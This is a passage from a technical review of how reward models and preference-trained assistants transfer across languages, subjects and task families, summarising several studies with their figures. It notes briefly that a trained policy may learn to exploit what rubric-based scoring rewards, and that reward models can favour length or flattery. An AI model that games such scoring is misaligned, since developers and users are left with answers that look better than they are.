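The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked their progress on 12 outside tests. All three steadily got better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, such as one with a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. Progress depended on model size in the six tests with known answers, which covered basic Python problems, difficult science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and precise instructions. The smallest model improved on none of them, the middle one improved slightly on Python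 but got worse on science, and the largest improved on all six.

On the three tests of subjective preferences, more data soon stopped helping models of any size and sometimes made the results worse. These tests used Arena votes, GPT-4 labels, and trained annotators' comparisons from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

Answer length is part of the explanation. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and slowly rose on the second. The model had first learned the easy rule that longer answers win, and it needed millions of pairs to learn the exceptions. As it relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who favour longer responses.

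But this can't be the whole explanation, because more forum data did not help on the HelpSteer2 comparisons either, where length and formatting had little effect.

A judge's instructions also affect scores that seem to measure subjective preference. When WorldPM models chose among 256 responses to each prompt, the chosen responses became shorter as training went on. Results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs on Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, where the judge picks the response that people would prefer, the largest model did best after only 0.6 million pairs.

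In WorldPM, training on forum data first also helped reward models learn from other preference data. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, once with the forum stage and once without. The forum stage raised its accuracy on Python problems from 70.5% to 78.8%, but on Arena votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. When the dataset used after the forum stage had 800,000 pairs, the gain on Python problems was only 0.1 points. As in the 2021 experiments, forum data helped most when the developer had few comparisons for the actual task.

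Starting from the forum-trained WorldPM also seemed to help in reinforcement learning. The team trained two reward models on the same internal preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy with GRPO. The policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on the company's own tests of code (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5). The gain in writing is hard to reconcile with the flat results on subjective preferences, and it comes from a single comparison.

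On the whole, training on more forum data helped most with judgements that developers can often replace with a test or a known answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect progress on subjective tasks to depend more on better annotation than on more preference pairs.

### From one language to another

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on judgements in one language and used it to improve responses in another. They tested this on summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The models they started from already handled all these languages.

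In the most successful human evaluations, people preferred the improved responses to those of the starting model more than 70% of the time. For summaries, the team used best-of-N sampling to test all 30 combinations of different source and target languages. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a large language model, the summaries chosen by the reward model won 58.8% of the time on average. The rate was 57.5% when the team instead translated the preference data into the target language and trained a new reward model on it. English was usually among the best source languages, perhaps because its annotations were more plentiful or more careful.

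Sometimes a reward model trained on another language worked better than one trained on the target language. The researchers suggest that each reward model picks up accidental preferences for certain words. Suppose Spanish summaries containing a stock phrase happened to get good ratings. A Spanish reward model would overrate the phrase, and a policy writing in Spanish could learn to repeat it. A reward model trained on German summaries would not have learned to overrate it.

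The evidence for this explanation is limited. A simple formula based only on which words a summary contained explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language, and 63% in other languages. The human evaluations also used only 100 or 250 examples for each pair of languages.

A reward model transfers more easily between languages than between many task families, since a good summary has to be accurate and cover the main points in any language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues expect judgements to differ more between languages when a task depends on culture.

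### Mixed results from HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained scalar reward models on different parts of HelpSteer3. One learned from the general, science and code comparisons, which were all in English. Another learned only from the multilingual ones, which cover 13 languages but not English. Both benchmarks below are in English:

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
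|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32,413 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The multilingual model had the best overall score on RM-Bench, despite being trained on a quarter of the data and no English. It scored lower on easy pairs but almost nine points higher on hard pairs, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted.

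The English and multilingual reward models differ mainly in that the English one favours longer responses much more. They were equally good at recognising errors when both responses were short, with the English model preferring the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong response was long and the correct one short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. If the gaps between scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the extra length cancelled about three-quarters of the advantage of being correct in the English model and about a quarter in the multilingual one.

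Training on both parts together gave a lower score on both benchmarks than training on either part alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the same difference in how the two parts treat style. The English comparisons outnumbered the others four to one, and the model trained on both parts did about as badly on hard pairs as the model trained only on the English part.

The topic of a set of comparisons was a poor predictor of which tasks it helped with. Removing the science and mathematics comparisons from the full dataset lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs from 82.7% to 75.8%, but removing the general comparisons instead lowered it more, to 74.1%. Removing the code comparisons raised accuracy on code from 66.1% to 68.4%. Each of these figures appears to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

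Some apparent transfer may also come from the starting model. The team filtered potentially unsafe prompts out of HelpSteer3, yet the team's English and multilingual reward models were right on 90.4% and 94.1% of RM-Bench's safety pairs. Much of this ability probably came from their starting model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

Generative reward models did better with the pooled data. The one trained on all of it scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, ahead of the English version at 73.4% and the multilingual one at 72.3%. On RM-Bench it matched the English version and scored 1.5 points below the multilingual one. Writing an assessment first may let these models apply a different standard to each request, but they also started from a different language model, which could explain the difference.

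The multilingual reward model led on RM-Bench but did not produce a better policy. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with each scalar reward model, using a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. However, each policy was trained on the prompts from its reward model's own training data, so the multilingual reward model's policy was trained without any English prompts. The results were also judged by language models, which may have scored longer answers higher, as the English reward model did.

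### What reward models memorise

The preference for length in the English model is an example of a shortcut, a feature that goes along with being preferred in the training data without being the reason. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts by measuring which preference pairs a reward model gets right only if it has already seen them. They used a quantity called counterfactual memorisation:

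$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. If p averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.4 when it is not, the value is 0.5. The reward model has memorised that choice, because it would not have predicted it after training on the other pairs alone. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.85, the value is only 0.05, because the model can predict the choice almost as well from the other pairs.

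Measuring how far a reward model carries over to new tasks requires training many reward models. The researchers used PRISM, which has responses from many language models, and the English part of Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses. They made 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, leaving each pair out of five of them. They kept all of a user's choices together so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another.

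The reward models got most pairs right whether or not they had trained on them. To find out how the remaining pairs differed, researchers recorded 84 features of each response, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, along with information about the users. They then trained a small network to predict memorisation from differences in these features.

In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model wrote each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of models users tended to like. When a usually unpopular model wrote the better response, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. This shortcut works well within PRISM but would be little use for judging models that didn't exist when the researchers collected the data.

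The reward models also applied simple rules too widely. They favoured longer or more complex responses, and compliance over refusal, and mostly had to memorise the exceptions. This is a problem for transfer to safety tasks, where refusing is sometimes right, and to tasks where a short answer is better.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but almost all had joined in a second round of recruitment. That group apparently wrote prompts or chose responses differently from the other users.

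Much of what the reward models memorised also came from pairs that users had found easy to judge. In PRISM, the further apart a user had rated two responses, the more confident the model became about that pair after training on it. On unseen pairs, the size of the user's preference made little difference to the model's confidence except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a better reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

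The main experiments used a model with one billion parameters. A smaller check on a model with 3 billion parameters gave closely matching results, though the larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The researchers do not extend their conclusions to models with more than 10 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the reward models that leading developers use.

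They also trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. The extra passes made memorisation easier to study but probably exaggerated it. The unseen pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the study identifies tendencies likely to harm transfer but doesn't measure transfer.

### Why the results differ

A reward model learns whatever predicts the choices in its source data. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of comparisons in the source task but only 40% in the target task. A reward model that scores responses only by length would be right 80% of the time on new source pairs and 40% of the time on target pairs. Another that scores them by their errors might be right 75% of the time on both. A developer who tested the two models only on source pairs would pick the length-based one, which is worse on the target task.

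Errors, omissions and irrelevant answers count against a response in many task families, so a reward model can learn to detect them from votes on mathematics or from comparisons in Chinese and Korean. Length, however, is a useful sign of quality in some datasets and misleading in others. This difference largely explains the conflicting results. It is why the English and multilingual models could find errors equally well and still differ by nine points on hard pairs.

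Judgments of taste depend on qualities that the preference data from a source task may never have covered, such as voice and pace in fiction. Adding more of that data doesn't help if none of the preferences in it depend on the qualities that matter in the target task.

The amount and variety of data may explain why shortcuts seem more serious in some studies than in others. WorldPM's training data included millions of pairs in which the shorter answer won, and accuracy on these pairs rose during training. PRISM has far fewer pairs, and the small models trained on it mostly learned its exceptions case by case. But the two studies also differ in model size and number of passes over the data, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

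### Attempts to improve transfer

One way to weaken shortcuts is to give less weight to the pairs that encourage them. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) alter features of each preferred response, such as formatting, wordiness or tone, while keeping the content. During training, they check how much these changes affect the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. For example, if the gap falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight in the loss drops from 1 to 0.6. If the altered response scores below the rejected one, the weight drops further, but never below 0.1.

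The team trained reward models on HelpSteer3 with and without this method. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with the method, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. The gains are useful, but the smaller model still did no better than guessing on the hard pairs. The weights had to change as the model learned. Setting them once before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%.

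Another approach uses unlabelled examples from the target. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model with two outputs. One learns preferences from labelled source pairs. The other, the critic, is trained to distinguish source texts from target texts using the model's internal representations. The rest of the network is trained to make this as hard as possible, so the preference output has to rely on features that the source and target share.

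The method is based on an upper limit for the reward model's error on the target:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \tfrac{1}{2}KW$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of texts would have to move to match the other. K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change between similar texts. Training is meant to reduce both the source error and W. The formula assumes that a single standard defines a good response in both sets. This is reasonable for the same legal question in English and Korean, but not for a bug fix and a bedtime story.

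Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The first three rows show accuracy, averaged over several datasets, and the last shows the rank correlation with human scores:

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers in English; the same kind translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
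| Forum answers rewritten in formal English; ordinary forum answers | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples; the full safety dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Parts of student essays; whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

For translated answers, DIAL did as well as training on labelled target data, but for essays it closed only about a seventh of the gap. A simpler method, which also trained the model to imitate preferred source responses, had a slightly higher rank correlation on essays, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Judging a whole essay involves qualities that a fragment of up to about 100 words can't show, such as how well the parts fit together.

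Matching source and target texts can also leave a reward model with the wrong rule. In a toy example, the model has to pick the odd one out from a list of foods. If the source lists always have one vegetable among fruits, the model may learn to pick "whatever isn't a fruit", which fails on other lists. DIAL learned the correct rule in such tests. But Wu and Choudhury note that if the target lists had one fruit among vegetables, the method could match the source's fruits with the target's vegetables and keep the wrong rule. The same could happen with two task families if the preferred responses are longer in one and shorter in the other.

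A reward model can also meet unfamiliar text without any change of task, because the policy's responses change during training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt then move closer together, leaving the policy with little to learn from. Their method, MetaRM, retrains the reward model without new labels. Each step has four parts:

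1. Measure how far apart the reward model scores the policy's new responses to the same prompt.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model to spread those scores further apart.
3. Calculate the usual loss on the old preference pairs with the adjusted model.
4. Use the result to update the original model.

MetaRM gives more influence to old pairs that also help to separate the new responses. The team alternated between retraining a reward model in this way and using it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. On helpfulness, human judges preferred the policy to one trained only by imitation 44% of the time after the first round, with many ties, then 69% after the third and 65% after the fourth. Results for harmlessness and summaries also rose and then dipped. On prompts from other dialogue datasets, MetaRM still beat ordinary training, but by a slightly smaller margin.

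MetaRM's weakness is that it encourages a wider spread of scores whether or not the responses are ranked correctly. If the reward model learned to favour length from the old pairs, the easiest way to separate new responses may be to score the longer ones even higher. Detecting this would require new judgements of the policy's responses.

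## How far a trained assistant carries over to new tasks

An assistant can do badly on a new task even if its reward model judges responses to that task well, because the assistant has to write good responses, while the reward model only has to recognise them. An assistant can also do well without help from preference training, because it may have learned to write news summaries, code or French beforehand. To measure transfer, researchers usually train an assistant on preferences from one task, test it on another, and compare it with one trained only by imitation.

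### Early results from OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues used policies trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts to summarise news articles. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and the news articles were longer and very different in style. Annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The policy with 6.7 billion parameters scored well above one trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. It scored almost as high as a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. Annotators rated the policy's summaries above human-written ones of equal length.

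The human-written summaries were easy to beat, since annotators preferred even the first three sentences of an article to those summaries. The comparison with the imitation policy is therefore better evidence that preference training helped. The reward model also carried over to news, where it agreed with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons, about as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%).

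Ouyang and colleagues first tested whether the preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 extended to new judges. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training annotators did. The team then tried the model on code and on languages other than English, which made up a tiny part of its training data. When they asked what a list named C was for in a short function, GPT-3 replied with multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained its purpose but made a small mistake. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts and InstructGPT wrote the story.

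The team chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often the model succeeded. InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 could also answer the question about code, but only about half the time. Preference training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT suggested several reasons instead of questioning the premise. The researchers suspect that it had not learned to question false assumptions because few training prompts contained them. Training also lowered its scores on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary documents into the training reduced these losses but did not remove all of them.

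### Better answers with less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared imitation, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling to see which stage of training helps on new tasks. They used models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

On Reddit summaries, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then imitation. The order was the same on news, where all three methods did worse by a similar amount. This drop seems to have come from the policy that wrote the summaries, not from the reward model. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among summaries written by the imitation policy, so if the reward model had failed on news, best-of-16 would have dropped more than imitation, but the two dropped equally. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and annotators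 also agree less often about news summaries.

Kirk and colleagues also tested general instruction following on two new sets of instructions. One came from several public datasets, and the other was harder, with instructions whose several steps often built on one another. RLHF gave the best results on both. Compared with familiar instructions, performance dropped by about the same amount for all three methods on the first set, but by much less for RLHF on the harder one. The team suggests that RLHF's advantage grows as requests become less familiar, though only the harder test showed this clearly.

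RLHF also made the outputs more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after imitation. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more similar. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more similar, so using a reward model can't fully explain that effect.

In the experiments, a stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although in theory it should keep the policy closer to the more varied imitation policy. The team found no meaningful loss of variety in instruction following, but its measures work poorly on longer texts.

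### Six training methods on unfamiliar subjects

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared more methods on three pairs of source and target:

- summaries of Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to engineering questions, then to cooking questions, both from Reddit
- responses to harmful requests about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm

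The experiments used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, in versions without assistant training. The six training methods were imitation, DPO, GRPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs of responses. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred response with a term that makes the rejected one less likely.

For the first two pairs, GPT-5 nano compared each output with a human-written one. The table shows how often Llama's summaries won after training on Reddit data alone. Each preference method was applied after Llama had been trained to imitate Reddit summaries.

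| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| Imitation only | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
| ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. They argue this is because DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas GRPO learns from new responses that change as the policy changes.

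The news scores support this conclusion less than the gaps do. DPO and GRPO were less than a point apart on news, and GRPO's gap is small partly because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit. Compared with imitation alone, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, while GRPO added 3 and 23. A developer who needed only news summaries would have little reason to prefer either method, but one who also needed Reddit summaries would choose DPO.

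Llama also had a gap of 29 points before any training, close to DPO's 32. Each win rate depends on the human-written summaries used for comparison, so equally good outputs can win more often on one dataset than on the other. Part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to what the policy learned.

GRPO did not show the same advantage on OLMo. After training on Reddit data alone, the gap was about one point for DPO and 8.3 points for GRPO. DPO's largest gap on OLMo was 30.6 points, after an imitation stage on news summaries. That policy won 91.0% of comparisons on Reddit and 60.4% on news, where the original model had won 39.1%. It had improved a great deal on both, but more on Reddit.

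Including examples from a new subject in the imitation stage can help a policy adapt to it, even without preference data for that subject. Llama's win rate on news rose from 36.1% to 57.3% when it imitated human-written summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised this to 68.5%, Llama's best news result without help from a stronger model. The gap was still 19 points, so a developer choosing the policy with the smallest gap would have rejected this one.

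The order of training also seemed to matter, although the reason is unclear. A model trained to imitate news summaries first and Reddit summaries second had a 56.4% win rate on news. The reverse order gave 35.2%, even though imitating news summaries alone had given 54.9%.

### When a small gap means little

Question-and-answer scores differed by at most about eight points between engineering and cooking. The team suggests that what makes an answer helpful is much the same in both subjects. But a small gap can also occur because training did little for the target subject. DPO on engineering preferences raised Llama's win rate on engineering questions from 54.6% to 60.7%, while its win rate on cooking questions barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.5%.

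The judge may also have missed differences in style. One user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey and whether they add flavour. The policy trained on engineering answers wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The researchers therefore added a judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong field's style. Under this judge, the win rate on cooking questions was 3.0 points lower for the policy that had only imitated engineering answers, and 3.8 points lower for the one also trained with DPO.

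This drop is weak evidence of an engineering style, because a policy trained to imitate only cooking answers also lost 3.5 points under the same judge. The new instructions may have made the judge stricter. In a separate check, the original judge agreed with individual people on 62% to 80% of the comparisons that they had not called ties, and the people agreed with one another on 69% to 77%.

The safety score is the share of responses that an automatic moderation tool did not flag. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences, Llama scored only 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. Poor transfer alone therefore can't explain the low violence score, since Llama had not learned to respond safely to cybercrime requests either.

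Transfer was clearer with KTO. Training on cybercrime labels without an imitation stage raised Llama's score on violence from 32.9% to 70.5% and OLMo's from 48.2% to 76.5%. However, a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, could score 100%. The test also covers only written replies, not actions by an agent.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

When a target task has prompts but no preference data, developers can generate preference data with another model, a technique called pseudo-labelling. Karouzos and colleagues had a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, write three responses to each target prompt, and treated each one as better than the response already in the dataset. They used these pairs for DPO and ORPO, and the same responses labelled individually for KTO. For PPO and GRPO, they used a reward model trained on the pairs, and for imitation, only the teacher's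 responses.

Pseudo-labelling, in which the model learns to imitate a teacher's summaries, gave by far the best results on news. Llama won 83.37% of comparisons after pseudo-labelling alone. Adding preference training did not raise the win rate, which was 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. A tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as all of it.

The test, in which GPT-5 nano compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones, favoured this method. Every training pair ranked the teacher's response above the original one, and in a check of 200 pairs the same judge preferred the teacher's news summary 96.5% of the time. The results show that a smaller model can learn to write summaries that this judge prefers, but the team did not check the judge's verdicts on summaries against human judgments.

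To find out whether the gain came from the teacher's skill or from the use of news articles, the researchers also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts:

| Data for training Llama | Method | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | Imitation | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | Imitation | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Teacher's news summaries | Imitation | 95.7% | 83.4% |
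| Original Reddit data | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Teacher's news summaries | DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The teacher's Reddit summaries improved results on news only modestly, while its news summaries improved them much more. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the subject the model will be tested on. But the news summaries also improved results on Reddit more than the Reddit summaries did, by 23 points when the model was trained by imitation. Something else about the news data, such as longer texts or fuller summaries, must have helped on both subjects. The researchers tested each pair of subjects in only one direction, so we can't tell whether preferences about news would also carry over to Reddit better than preferences about Reddit carry over to news.

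In the safety test, nearly all the pseudo-labelled policies scored above 95% on violence. One exception was OLMo with DPO. OLMo scored 95.6% after imitating the teacher, but adding DPO on the teacher's pairs lowered this to 63.1%.

Pseudo-labelling also made the policy's outputs much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The figure was 0.46 after the policy learned to imitate Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences. It fell to 0.07 when the policy learned to imitate the teacher, with or without DPO. GRPO with pseudo-labels kept more variety, at 0.25.

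Similarity between repeated attempts matters little to someone who wants a single accurate summary, but similarity between summaries of unrelated articles matters more. The pseudo-labelled DPO policy began its summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing with "The article discusses", then described what the author argued or advised. This full pattern appeared in about 10% of the policy's summaries, almost the same rate as in the teacher's, but in only about 0.2% of human-written ones. The policy had copied the teacher's habits along with its skill, which the judge's win rates did not show.

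### From medicine to law, finance and chemistry

Training on medical tasks can also improve answers in other professions. Dai and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, the larger of the models they trained on medical tasks with repaired rubrics. A GPT model wrote the tasks and the rubrics, and the training used no human preference data.

The team then tested the policy on other tasks without further training. Human experts had written the rubrics for the tests in other professions. The table shows the percentage of rubric points before training and the gain in percentage points from training with unrepaired or repaired rubrics:

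| Test | Tasks | Before training | Gain, unrepaired rubrics | Gain, repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 550 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Expert reports in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting | 40 | 34.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Difficult medical questions | 1,000 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 10.3 |

In the first test, repaired rubrics raised scores by 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. The gains on reports were largest in chemistry, at 13.2 points, and consulting, at 11.0, but each of those subjects had only ten tasks. Repairing the rubrics made almost no difference in physics. Even after the gains in finance and law, the policy earned only about a quarter of the available points.

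The tasks differ in subject but have much in common. In both training and testing, the policy could search for information, and a model scored its answers against a list of specific points. The policy may have learned to find the relevant facts and state them precisely, which is useful in any profession, but it may also have learned what this kind of scoring rewards. The expert-written rubrics make it less likely that the policy was only exploiting flaws in model-written ones, but people would have to compare the answers to show how much better they are for a client. The tests also provide little evidence about tasks that have no list of required content, such as writing fiction.

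### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Some researchers have tried to prove when training on a limited set of prompts will work on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the usual objective of a high reward with a KL penalty. They assume that the reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum of fixed features:

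$$r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here φ is a list of numbers that describe the response, such as how correct or how vivid it is, and θ* is the list of their true weights. The policy has its own weights, θ, which training should bring close to θ*. Under further assumptions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one has an upper limit that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve the limit.

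The most important of these assumptions is feature coverage. The features of every possible response, including responses to new prompts, must be almost entirely combinations of features that varied during training. Any part left over must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The formula for the direction in which training moves the policy's weights shows why this matters:

$$\nabla J = V(\theta^* - \theta)$$

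V is a matrix that measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Suppose there are two features, correctness and narrative voice, with true weights of 2 and 1, and the policy starts with both weights at 0. The training prompts all ask for bug fixes, so the responses differ in correctness but not in voice. If the variance of correctness is 0.25, the first update is in the direction

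$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on correctness rises towards 2, but the weight on voice stays at 0 however many bug fixes the developer adds. When the policy later writes a story, its training does not make it more likely to produce a better voice.

A new task can therefore be covered even if its subject never appeared in training. Medical answers may differ from each other in ways similar to legal answers, such as whether they give the exact threshold or leave out an exception. This would fit the gains that Dai and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that their tasks meet the assumption. To prepare for a task that is not covered, a developer would need training prompts whose responses differ in the qualities that matter for that task.

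Li and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that training uses the true reward for every response, so a policy with perfect coverage could still go wrong if the reward model favours length or flattery. They warn that people's real preferences may not follow a weighted sum, in which case the formula could understate the errors. They tested the theory only in simulations, including some with 24 and 32 features, where the shortfall shrank at the predicted rate. A real language model has far more features, most of them unnamed, so developers still have to test the assistant on the new task.

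## Training one assistant on many task families

A general assistant uses a single set of parameters to write code, solve equations and tell stories. Training it on one task family may improve its performance on another or damage it through interference, and the same can happen in reward models. Developers try to limit interference by choosing the order of training, controlling individual updates, or training specialist models and combining them afterwards.

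### Mixing families or taking turns

In mixed training, every batch contains prompts from all the families, and each response gets the reward for its family. Every update reflects all the families, so a skill is less likely to fade unnoticed. The drawback is that quick and slow tasks have to share a schedule. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a separate stage for software engineering, whose tasks take so long to run that they would hold up the others.

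In sequential training, the model learns one task family after another. Each stage can have its own settings, such as a higher limit on response length for mathematics than for chat, and developers can add a new family to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. But later stages do not reward the model for keeping what it learned earlier.

### A model that lost some of its mathematics

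Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, compared the two approaches using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on code, mathematics, academic questions and creative writing, with 5,120 examples of each. Programs checked the answers to the mathematics problems and academic questions, and the reward for code was the share of tests passed.

Only creative writing had a preference-based reward. A larger Qwen model compared each response with a reference text and scored the response 1 if it was better, 0.5 if comparable and 0 if worse.

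The table shows test scores after each stage of sequential training, followed by a short return to mathematics:

| Test | Start | Code | Mathematics | Questions | Writing | Return to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| Questions | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
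| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |
| Average | 53.96 | 63.90 | 64.79 | 63.76 | 64.25 | 66.39 |

Code training raised the mathematics score by 16 points before the mathematics stage began. The question stage caused the largest drop, lowering the mathematics score by 6.59 points while raising the question score by 1.82. Creative writing training lowered the mathematics score by another 2.24 points. In this experiment, the question stage, which used checked answers, therefore interfered more than the creative writing stage, which used preferences.

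Returning to mathematics for 135 steps recovered nearly all of the loss, while the writing score fell by only 0.56. The resulting average was 66.39, close to the 67.27 that four separate specialists averaged, each on its own subject.

Mixed training averaged 65.62, higher than the original sequence but lower than the repaired one. It did worst on code, at 48.61 compared with 52.67 for the code specialist. The team also tried ending the sequence with a short mixture of all four families. This averaged 65.82, but the mathematics score recovered only to 63.54.

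These comparisons slightly favour the return to mathematics, because the full sequence with the return took 1,350 steps, while the selected mixed model had trained for 1,035. The final mixture also spent only part of its 150 steps on mathematics. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of less than a point between methods may be due to chance, though a drop of nearly nine points in mathematics is much less likely to be.

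Training in a different order might have avoided most of the drop in performance. When the team trained a model on questions first and mathematics second, it scored 65.33 in mathematics and 63.00 on questions, close to the specialist models' 66.84 and 63.31. The size of the drop also seems to depend on the model, since question training lowered a Phi model's mathematics score only from 48.14 to 47.56.

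Part of the improvement in writing scores may reflect the preferences of the Qwen model that judged the writing in both training and testing. The same model also wrote half of the reference texts used in training.

### Why the gradients looked unrelated

A gradient shows how changing each parameter would affect performance on the current task. Researchers often check whether two families conflict by calculating the cosine between their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For mathematics and questions, Ding and colleagues found a cosine close to zero throughout mixed training, which would suggest that neither task had much effect on the other.

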